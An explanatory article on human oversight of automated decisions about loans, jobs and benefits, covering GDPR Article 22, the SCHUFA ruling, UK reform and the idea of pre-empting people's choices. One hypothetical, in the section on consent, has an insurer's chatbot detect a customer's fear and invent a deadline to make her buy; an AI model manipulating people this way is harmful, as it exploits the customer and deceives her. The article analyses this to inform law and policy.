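# Human oversight of AI decisions that pre-empt people's choices in health, education, employment and private life

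## How automated decisions about people are made, and where a human can step in

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces or largely determines from data about them. Hospitals, insurers, universities, employers and banks now use such decisions to settle who gets treatment, a university place, a job or a loan. Some newer products act on a person's behalf before that person has chosen anything. Human oversight of AI decisions means any arrangement by which people can check, change or stop them. Laws usually try to keep a human answerable for these decisions, and much of the dispute is about what that human must do and how well people do it.

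An automated decision often involves two organisations. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, calls the one that develops the system the provider and the one that uses it to make decisions the deployer. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and its customers may never hear of the provider.

### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 10,000 euros on a bank's website. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual steps: the organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The bank then acts on the outcome and keeps some record of it.

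The data include what she typed into the form and, in most cases, her payment history from a credit agency. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, expected organisations to rely more and more on data that third parties already held, until they could make a decision without any specific input from the person concerned. A mistake in the file then affects every later step unless someone compares the file with her own account. Bygrave also distinguishes between two refusals that look alike from outside. A bank's computer evaluates her as a person if it refuses her after analysing how she has paid her debts, but not if it refuses her cash because her account is empty.

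The score is a prediction from a model that the provider has fitted to the records of past borrowers. Given her data, the model might return an 8% chance that she will fail to repay. That number alone does not determine whether she gets the loan.

Someone has to choose the level of risk at which a bank stops lending. If the bank earns 1,000 euros on a loan the customer repays and loses 9,000 on one the customer does not, its expected gain at a default probability of p is 1,000(1 − p) − 9,000p. This is positive when p is below 10%, so a bank with its threshold there lends to an applicant whose estimated risk is about 8%. A second bank charges less interest, earning 500 euros on a good loan and losing 9,500 on a bad one, so it breaks even at 5% and refuses her. If the estimate is accurate, about 92 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid, but the second bank refuses them all. The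 formula leaves out what those applicants lose by being refused. A manager could include those losses, or could refer everyone between 5% and 15% to a member of staff. Where to set the threshold, whose losses to count and which cases to refer are all choices about how to treat people, even if nobody at the bank remembers making them.

A credit score can be hard to separate from the lending decision when one company produces the score and the lender, a different company, almost always follows it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

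The action is what reaches the applicant, whether an offer, a refusal, or an offer on particular terms. Refusals get most of the attention, but an offer can also be less than the applicant could have had, and the applicant may well be content with it. Bygrave's example is a loan-assessment program that offers less because it leaves out certain details of the applicant's life.

The last step is to record the decision. A useful record includes the data as they stood that day, the score, the model version, the threshold in force and the action taken. The French Commission informatique et libertés (1975), a government commission on computing and civil liberties, faced the objection that programs were too numerous and changed too often to preserve. It accepted the difficulty but still wanted the reasoning behind a program archived wherever the program's use had appreciable consequences for people.

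### Four points of entry

People can step in when they set the rule, just before the action, while the system runs, or after the action. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these positions by whether the system would still produce its decision if the human did nothing.

People can first step in when the rule is set. A committee at the bank picks the 10% threshold, excludes some kinds of data and caps the size of loan that software may grant alone. These choices have the widest effect because they apply to every application, although the committee sees none of the applicants. Baum and Laux count setting the rule as involvement in a running system only if people can later revise it in light of the results; otherwise it is ordinary design.

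A human in the loop is a person who must act before the system's output takes effect. At the bank, this is the loan officer, who must approve every offer or refusal. Baum and Laux call this position a gate, because no decision goes out while the officer is away. The position guarantees only that someone signs off on each decision. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include humans as a basic rubber stamp. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each case as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises.

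A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in. Baum and Laux call this a switch. It differs from a gate in what happens when the human does not respond. On the scale of automation levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. A loan officer who is called away from the desk therefore blocks the decision at level 5 and lets it through at level 6. A watcher must also stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, while losing practice in the work itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983 among the "ironies of automation".

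Review after the action takes two forms. An auditor at the bank may read a sample of last month's refusals and have the threshold changed, which helps later applicants but not those in the sample. Or the woman may complain and get her own case reopened, but by then she may have lost whatever she needed the money for. Whether the review comes before or after a decision takes effect matters more than how long the delay is. If the bank holds all refusals until Friday and a reviewer reads them before they go out, Baum and Laux class that with live watching, because the reviewer can still change each decision.

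A reviewer, in either position, is the person whose job is to check a system's output, and an override is a reviewer's decision that differs from that output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the phrase "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. They can oversee a very large system but notice harm to an individual late. The paper recommends combining the positions according to the stakes. For example, a bank could let software grant small loans while a person monitors it, and require an officer's approval for loans above a certain sum or to vulnerable customers.

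One person often holds two positions at once. Baum and Laux consider this a problem because an officer who signs every decision has become part of the process and may lack the distance to criticise it. They use "human oversight" only for people with the preparation and the means to correct a system from outside. The everyday sense is broader and covers all four points where a human can step in. Where a bank has nobody else to assign, they suggest a second, independent reviewer who looks at the overall pattern of decisions.

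Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, weakens all of these arrangements. An officer who has the woman's steady salary slips on the desk and a poor score on the screen shows this bias by going with the score only because the computer produced it. Baum and Laux suggest judging a reviewer's independence by asking whether the reviewer could have formed the same judgement without the system. An officer who reads the bank statements before the score probably could, but one who has learned over the years to see risk as the model represents it may not be able to, even when overriding a particular score.

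### The fears behind the law

Lawmakers addressed the human role in these decisions long before current systems existed. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that law regularly affects whether humans stay in the loop or leave it. European rules on the subject began with a scandal over SAFARI, a French government plan to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. In March 1974, *Le Monde* ran a headline that played on the name and suggested a hunt for the French, as Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté*. The government dropped the name and set up a commission, which reported the following year.

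The Commission informatique et libertés found few actual violations of liberty by computer in France, but it worried about what was coming, particularly because computers had a reputation for never making mistakes. That reputation would give authority to results based on bad data or slanted reasoning, and the people who used the results would have an interest in invoking it. The Commission considered it a "démission" (abdication) to leave the judgement of human situations entirely to a computer. It gave the example of a business owner who loses a loan because of a program he does not know, which used data he could not check.

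France's data protection law of January 1978 addressed automated decisions in two ways. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any judgement of human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile when judging someone's conduct, but not as the *sole* basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them. The word "sole" allowed computers to assist with decisions, and later European rules kept it.

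Bygrave quotes two reasons that European Commission officials gave when drafting a directive for all member states. In 1990 they feared that people would lose any influence over decisions affecting them that institutions made on the basis of a "data shadow". In 1992 they feared what amounts to automation bias, that decision-makers might give too much weight to a result with an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

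Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely on automated processing". According to Bygrave, the right applied only if four conditions were all met. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal or otherwise significant effects on the person, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and the processing had to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. Governments could satisfy the article by letting individuals invoke the right, as Norway did, or by prohibiting the decisions, as Belgium did.

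The Commission's 1992 commentary used lending as its example. A bank could approve a loan on the applicant's credit score alone, but if the score was negative, it had to protect the applicant's interests, for instance by delaying its answer until a person had reviewed the case. The final article contained a similar exception for contracts in which the person got what they had asked for. Bygrave objected that approval can also harm applicants, for example when they get worse terms than they deserve.

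He read "solely" to cover any decision in which no person has real influence on the outcome. On that reading, the article would still have applied to a bank whose officials signed decisions without assessing them. In practice the question seldom arose. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls the 1995 provision a "dead letter" and notes that credit scoring appears to escape this kind of rule, because in theory a manager makes the decision and the score only assists.

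The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, replaced the directive in May 2018 and kept the rule as Article 22, with an explicit mention of profiling. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent permits an automated decision, that person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), some call Article 22 the "Kafka provision", a nickname that fits the fear of a procedure deciding something important about a person without any human having to answer for it.

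### Systems that write and act

All these rules were developed for programs that sort people by a profile or a score. Generative models, which produce text, can instead read an applicant's bank statements and write that her income "appears unstable". The bank has set no threshold for that phrase, so its weight depends on how the officer reads it. An officer who reads the summary instead of the statements lacks the independent evidence that could expose a mistake. Bygrave argued that a process labelled "advice" can still be a decision if the organisation is likely to act on it, so calling the text advice does not settle whether it is a decision.

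Agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, change other steps in the process. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at TD, the Canadian-American bank, that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. As described, the agent doesn't decide anything about the loan, but it affects what the person making the decision will find in the file.

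According to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026), a real estate professional can prompt MAYA, an AI agent from the mortgage software company Tavant, to write an instant pre-approval letter for a specific buyer and amount. Tavant's platform supports more than 400,000 borrowers. The letter requires a human prompt, but the professional who gives it need not have assessed the buyer's finances. The speed also leaves little room for a loan officer to approve the letter, so the lender's control lies mainly in the limits it sets beforehand and what it can check afterwards.

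Baum and Laux argue that the speed, opacity and scale of agents may defeat people who try to correct individual actions, while limits set in advance can still work. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Cao (2026) gives banks similar advice in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, saying they should establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. A log of scores was enough to reconstruct a scoring decision, but for checking agents afterwards, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for a record of actions. PYMNTS likewise reports that lenders' agents need unalterable logs of everything they do. Limits set in advance also miss some problems. A cap on the loan amount would stop an agent from promising a home buyer too much, but it would not stop the agent from sending a letter that offers her less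 than she could have borrowed and so restricts which houses she will consider before she has looked at any.

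## What it means for a system to pre-empt a person's choice

The home buyer with the pre-approval letter still chooses her own house, and nobody has refused her anything. A ban on pre-empting people's choices might have to cover cases like hers as well as refusals. The phrase comes from a political declaration that does not define it, so it is hard to say how far the ban should go.

The Council of the European Union's *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade* (2022) includes a chapter on freedom of choice, in which the EU's Parliament, Council and Commission commit to ensuring that technologies such as AI are "not used to pre-empt people's choices", for example in health, education, employment and private life. Negotiators settled on this wording in November 2022. The January draft used "pre-determine" instead, as Out-Law News reported. *European Declaration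 on Digital Rights and Principles Signed* (Pingen, 2023) reports that the three institutions' presidents signed the declaration on 15 December 2022. The same chapter contains a separate commitment to human supervision of outcomes that affect safety and fundamental rights, so the drafters presumably thought supervision would not address every pre-empted choice. The preamble calls the text declaratory and without effect on legal rules, so nobody can sue on it.

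### Predictions made for someone else's benefit

In 2013 the legal scholars Ian Kerr and Jessica Earle defined the idea more precisely by sorting predictions according to their purpose. People use consequential predictions to learn what is likely to follow from their actions, as when a lawyer predicts how a court will rule so that a client can stay out of trouble. A preferential prediction is a guess about what someone will like, usually made to sell it to them. A preemptive prediction is an estimate of what would follow from letting a person do something, which a state or company uses to reduce that person's future options. One of their examples is the no-fly list, which keeps people off planes because of what they might do on board.

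The same prediction can be consequential or preemptive, depending on how it is used. An 8% risk of default is a consequential prediction if the bank tells the applicant about it and she uses it to decide whether she can afford the debt. It becomes preemptive when the bank with the 5% threshold refuses her. Kerr's related book chapter, *Prediction, Presumption, Preemption*, describes this as a change of standpoint. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted legal predictions to serve ordinary people, whereas Kerr saw machines making predictions about individuals for the benefit of institutions. In *Do AI systems have politics?*, Tafani uses the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that predict an individual's future so that someone can make a decision about that person.

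Kerr and Earle worried that prediction would replace proof. Someone can be put on a no-fly list without having done anything, and nobody tests the evidence in their presence. They therefore wanted people to be able to examine and contest predictions made about them. But their definition requires an intention to reduce someone's options, so it excludes the pre-approval letter, whose sender wants to sell a mortgage, and a property website that shows a buyer only forty of four hundred houses because it predicts she will like them. The declaration's wording is broad enough to cover both cases.

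### Four kinds of pre-emption

The simplest kind of pre-emption is deciding about a person before anyone has heard from them. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. A reviewer can correct this kind of pre-emption by listening to the affected person, if the reviewer has the power to change the result and does so before the home goes to someone else.

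Review works much less well when a system removes options before the person acts. Kerr and Earle noted that companies were starting to search data for job candidates instead of waiting for applications. A nurse the search passes over never learns about the job, so she doesn't know to complain, and no file on her reaches a reviewer. An auditor could still compare the people the search finds with those it misses and have the company change its search rule, which would help later candidates.

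A system can also remove people's options before they act by hiding what its decisions depend on. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque decision does this harm even when it is accurate and fair. A job applicant rejected for weak references can plan to get better ones for her next attempt only if she learns that they were the reason. Having a second person or machine check the refusal does not tell her this. She needs to know, ideally before she applies, which changes to her application would change the outcome. Vaassen's argument also applies to a hiring committee whose reasoning is opaque, so putting a human in charge would not by itself solve the problem.

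A system may also choose on the person's behalf, as when software predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would want or an AI agent renews its user's insurance. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, call this heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy. A doctor's review of the prediction is useful because the doctor may notice that it leaves out something the patient once said. But if the doctor then picks the treatment, the choice has only moved from the software to the doctor. The choice is the patient's own if the patient gave consent beforehand that was specific enough to cover the case. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues accept that people give up some autonomy whenever they use a convenient service, but they want people to decide when and in what form they do so.

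Consent does not protect people from manipulation. Suppose an insurer's chatbot detects that a customer is frightened and invents a deadline to make her buy. She agrees to the purchase, and she might just as readily tick a box accepting personalised persuasion. A reviewer reading the conversation later may see only a willing customer. Because manipulation affects the judgment a person would use to consent to it, the sensible legal response is to ban it.

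### Matching the law to the problem

| Legal form | Example | What it reaches best | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a practice | AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, and some removal of options | Anything outside the listed practices |
| Ban on solely automated decisions | GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about an unheard person | Systems that shape a decision which a human formally makes |
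| Duty of human review | Human oversight of high-risk systems under the AI Act | Mistakes in individual cases | People who never become a case |
| Right to refuse automation | A right to opt out in favour of a human | Choices made on a person's behalf | People who do not know about the system or have no workable alternative |

Article 5 contains several bans, only some of which have exceptions. Clause (a) covers manipulation. According to the German regulator's guidance, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, it applies only when someone markets or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and harm follows or is reasonably likely. The Act requires that harm to be significant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even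 when nobody intended to manipulate. Clause (b) protects people from systems that exploit them because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Neither clause has an exception for human review or consent. The harm condition leaves a large gap, though. If the frightened customer ends up with a policy that is slightly too expensive, the chatbot has pre-empted her choice but probably hasn't violated Article 5.

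Clause (c) bans social scoring, meaning scores that draw on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over a period of time and lead to certain kinds of bad treatment. One kind is treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour, in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. This clause is the closest to Kerr and Earle's worry about options that vanish because of a prediction. Most scoring in Europe falls outside it and counts as high-risk instead, which makes it lawful under conditions. *Scoring EU Citizen in the AI Era* argues, however, that the clause is flexible enough to cover some disproportionate scoring by banks or public bodies. The word "disproportionate" could support that reading, but it leaves unclear which scoring is banned.

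Clause (d), on crime prediction, works differently because human involvement can exempt a system from the ban. It prohibits assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, systems outside the ban still count as high-risk and need safeguards, including human intervention. The remaining original clauses concern face databases, emotion recognition at work and in education, biometric sorting and live facial recognition by police, and have less to do with choice.

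Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Article 5 has also contained two newer bans since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not agreed to them. For intimate images of adults, the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the depicted person's consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Without that consent, the ban would apply even if a provider's employee reviewed and approved every image, because the choice belongs to the person in the picture.

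Rules against solely automated decisions are broader and require less of the organisation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted a version in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether a court can safely leave an offender in the community. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge in the loop. A duty of human review goes further by giving that person a task, though the task can be small. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they must revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The claimant has had a hearing, but if her testimony leads a referee to disagree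 with the draft, changing it takes more effort than signing it.

A right to refuse automation lets the affected person decide whether a machine is used. Huq reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a general opt-out, which makes it partly a right of this type. Noema's *The Right To Be Free From Automation* finds a similar unease in the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document. Such a right works well for the AI agent and the patient prediction, where a person can refuse in advance, but it doesn't help the nurse who never heard of the job.

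### What the declarations ask for

Several non-governmental bodies have asked for more than these laws provide. Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) has the strictest wording: "Decisions that deeply affect people's lives must always remain in human hands." Read literally, this would rule out an automatic mortgage approval that the applicant requested and is happy with. But the declaration does not define "in human hands", so Nevada could argue that a referee's signature is enough. The declaration is the association's policy, and the association calls on governments and companies to turn it into rules.

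The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (January 2026) is softer on this point. It calls for humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, and to have the authority and capacity to override it. An employer that delegates hiring to software has made that choice, but the applicant had no part in it. In passages closer to law, the declaration states that organisations should not be able to use AI as a liability shield, and that AI doing the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers should meet their duties of care and informed consent. A legislature could adopt these provisions with some drafting, but the signatories have agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles.

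The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of church teaching, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on capital and labour. That date connects AI to the church's earlier teaching on work. An encyclical has moral authority for Catholics, but it does not give a rejected applicant a legal claim against a bank.

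All this may still matter to the law eventually. Shany (2023) examined how campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights, and found that they usually relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Declarations can supply the moral claims and some sign of support, but they are weaker on the analysis. The claim that a human decision is better in itself is the obvious place to test that analysis.

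### Does a person need a human decision?

Huq doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for one: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, defects in how machines reach a decision, and wider harm to society. In his view, none of them justifies the right in general. He would replace it with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His argument mainly concerns decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has plenty of past data on, such as welfare, hiring and bail. It leaves out many matters that courts now settle at trial.

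One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgement and found such pipes at a far lower rate. This is good evidence that preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. It is weaker evidence about decisions on people, who, unlike pipes, can explain themselves.

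The chance to be heard seems the strongest reason to want a human involved, but a human need not make the first decision. Catherine Taylor needed someone who would look at her case and could change the result. A prompt and serious review of a machine's decision would have given her that. Huq thinks claims to a human decision depend more on when people get involved than on whether they do. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, which is consistent with this view. Where waiting for a review would cause the harm, as with an eviction, the hearing has to come before the decision.

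Discretion, the power to depart from a rule when a case does not fit it, matters most for unusual people. A woman who spent ten years caring for a parent may appear in a bank's data as someone who has never earned anything. There are few records of cases like hers, so her case falls partly outside the decisions that Huq assigns to machines. In ordinary cases, which are the majority, discretion may only mean that two officers give similar applicants different answers.

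Mercy is harder to fit into Huq's scheme. A model might predict correctly that a tenant will fall behind on the rent, and a housing officer might give her the flat anyway because she has two small children and nowhere to go. Better calibration is irrelevant to that decision, and an officer who must follow the score cannot make it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object on similar grounds to the common argument that machines must be an improvement because humans decide so badly. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. But a council can also write mercy into a rule, such as an exemption for families with small children, so that nobody has to depend on an officer's mood.

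The need to hold someone responsible is an even weaker reason to have a person decide each case. Someone ought to answer for Taylor's lost housing, but that could be the agency that bought the software. If a junior official signs every result, the agency may find it easier to blame the official.

Huq's alternative has its own difficulty. In statistics, a calibrated model is one whose probabilities match what happens, so that about 8 of every 100 people with a score of 8% default. Take 100 borrowers, half with a true risk of 2% and half with a true risk of 14%. A crude model that gives everybody 8% is calibrated, and so is a sharper one that scores each group correctly. The bank with the 10% threshold lends to all 100 if it uses the crude model, but to only 50 if it uses the sharper one. Calibration in this sense does not determine which of these treatments a borrower is owed. Huq evidently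 means something broader by the word, since he expects the new right to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination, but then much of the argument about fair treatment becomes an argument about how to define calibration.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity, and argues that the law should not rely only on humans in the loop to foster human agency. This seems right in part. Hearing, discretion and mercy are reasons to give people access to someone with the power to override a result, and Vaassen's argument is a reason to tell them beforehand what will count in the decision, but neither requires a human to make every decision. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, also suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually call for decisions by AI.

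### When a person defers freely

Some people already ask a machine what to do and then do it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called reasons "pre-emptive" when they replace a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator accept the ruling as a pre-emptive reason, and each then acts on it instead of on their own view of the merits.

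Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the output of a highly reliable AI system should work the same way for beliefs. The main argument for this, which Lange traces to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is the system's track record. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 cases out of 100 and a patient in 70, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 34 cases, and the system will be right in 27 of those. A patient who always follows the system gets 90 right, while one who follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

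Lange nevertheless rejects full replacement. A system's output may not reflect everything its user knows, and the system's general success can lead her to assume that it does. If the system gives no reasons, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with its output has nothing to check that output against. Lange proposes that the user instead treat the output as a weighty reason among others. She would defer to it by default, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system was tested, there are signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable source disagrees, or she has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

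The last condition can help even a user who is usually less accurate than the system. Suppose that in 4 of the 100 cases the patient knows of a symptom missing from her file, and that in those 4 the system is right once and she is right three times. If she overrides it only in those cases, she gets 92 right. Overriding helps her because she can tell when to do it. Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for default deference, though some narrow, well-tested medical imaging tools come close.

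A person can act on a pre-emptive reason, in Raz's sense, without anyone having pre-empted her choice, because she chose to defer. This holds only if she could have declined, and Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe how this can fail. In what they call forced over-reliance, people use a system because they would otherwise be shut out of something they need. In passive over-reliance, they drift into depending on it through overconfidence or weariness. A person who gave real permission years ago may by now be passively over-reliant, and a reminder that she can take the decision back would help her more than another consent form.

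The kind of question on which a person defers to a system also matters. A system may have an excellent record on whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and she can follow it on that point and still decide for herself whether the side effects are worth it. There is no comparable record on how much she minds the side effects. Lange's argument is about beliefs and does not cover what a person ought to want.

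One person cannot agree to defer to a system on another's behalf. A loan officer may trust a score as freely as a patient trusts a diagnosis, but the applicant has not agreed to rely on it. If the officer never looks at the salary slips that show the applicant's new job, the software has in effect decided the application before anyone answerable to her has thought about it.

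## Which decisions the rules cover

Whether a law on automated decisions applies depends on how much the decision matters to the person and how much of it the machine made. Lawmakers have set quite different thresholds for both. Under some laws, a loan applicant can lose her rights because an officer signed the refusal, even if the officer never opened her file.

Suppose an employer advertises a job and gets 1,000 applications. Its software predicts from each application how well the person would do the job, ranks the applicants, sends rejections to the lowest 600 and passes the other 400 to a recruiter. At three minutes per application, this cuts the recruiter's reading time from 50 hours to 20.

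### "Solely" in the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right to be free of decisions "based solely on automated processing", and it counts profiling as such processing. The right applies only if the decision produces "legal effects concerning him or her" or "similarly significantly affects him or her".

Ending someone's housing benefit has a legal effect because it changes what the person is entitled to. Rejecting a job application usually changes no legal entitlement, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect. The effect on the 600 is therefore significant enough to be covered. Seeing one shoe advert instead of another normally doesn't have a significant enough effect.

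The word "solely" refers to how much of the decision the machine made, and the kind of software is irrelevant. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to reject everyone without a degree and nobody looks at the results, that is automated processing just as much as a neural network's prediction is.

A decision that meets both tests is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The employer in the example would probably argue that it needs the tool to enter into an employment contract. That argument is doubtful, because a recruiter could read every application in 50 hours.

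### When the score is itself the decision

The word "solely" is hard to apply when two companies share the work. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the result to banks. If only the bank's step counts as a decision, and someone at the bank takes part in it, then formally neither company has made a solely automated decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose what data it held and how it had reached the score, and to erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it merely informed its customers, who made the decisions.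 The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU in October 2021.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22(1) of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision, automated processing alone must have produced it, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The calculation by the credit agency SCHUFA was plainly automated profiling. On the third condition, Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from a London barristers' chambers, notes the finding that a poor score leads to refusal of a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore significantly affected OQ before anyone at the bank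 acted. The court held that an agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The court warned that treating SCHUFA's score as only preparation for the bank's decision would create "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 and "a lacuna in legal protection", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. TLT, a British law firm, explains that people can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the bank could not provide it because it did not have it. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score works.

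In the same judgment, the CJEU described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. Governments can therefore no longer treat it as a right that individuals must claim, as the 1995 directive allowed. The court did not settle whether SCHUFA could rely on an exception. It had serious doubts about the German scoring statute but left the national court to examine it. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* highlights that a national law may not fix in advance how the interests of the company and the individual balance out.

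The court gave no figure for "draws strongly", and the choice of measure matters. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank, 1,000 of them with poor scores. The bank refuses 970 of the applicants with poor scores and, for other reasons, 2,700 of the 9,000 with good scores. Its decisions match the score in 7,270 cases, or about 73%, which makes the staff look fairly independent. But an applicant with a poor score has a 97% chance of refusal, and this seems the more relevant number because the court's reasoning concerned people with poor scores. It shows that very little that happens after scoring helps those applicants, though it doesn't prove that the staff are careless, since a careful officer might also refuse most people who are bad risks.

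The same reasoning should apply in hiring when an outside company ranks the candidates and the employer nearly always follows the ranking. It is less certain to apply when the employer runs the tool itself, because the employer is then responsible for the whole process and the gap that troubled the court is smaller. A court could still decide that the ranking was the real decision.

### Britain's version

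The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A(1) treats a decision as solely automated when "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is a "significant decision" if it produces a legal effect for the person or "has a similarly significant effect".

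Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations specifying that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore reclassify a whole category of decisions without a new act of Parliament.

This definition probably changes the scope of the old rule very little, since on Bygrave's reading "solely" already covered empty signatures. The legal consequence has changed much more. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. A British employer can now usually let software reject the 600 without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided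 it gives them the required safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is still revising its advice, and its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance, updated on 31 March.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a duty under data protection law. Article 22A does not cover an employer whose recruiter properly assesses each rejection before it goes out. Otherwise, the employer is covered and must provide human review afterwards if a rejected applicant asks for it. LOTI says that review must be "more than a token gesture", and much depends on whether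 outsiders can tell a token review from a proper one.

British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Brexit. Article 22A also emphasises the human's part in the final decision, so a British lender could argue that a credit agency's score is only an input, however closely the lender follows it.

### Article 22 in the Brussels negotiations

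Article 22 was unchanged in December 2026, though a proposal to amend it was under negotiation. The European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, in November 2025. Its data part, which includes changes to the GDPR, has not become law, although its AI part has.

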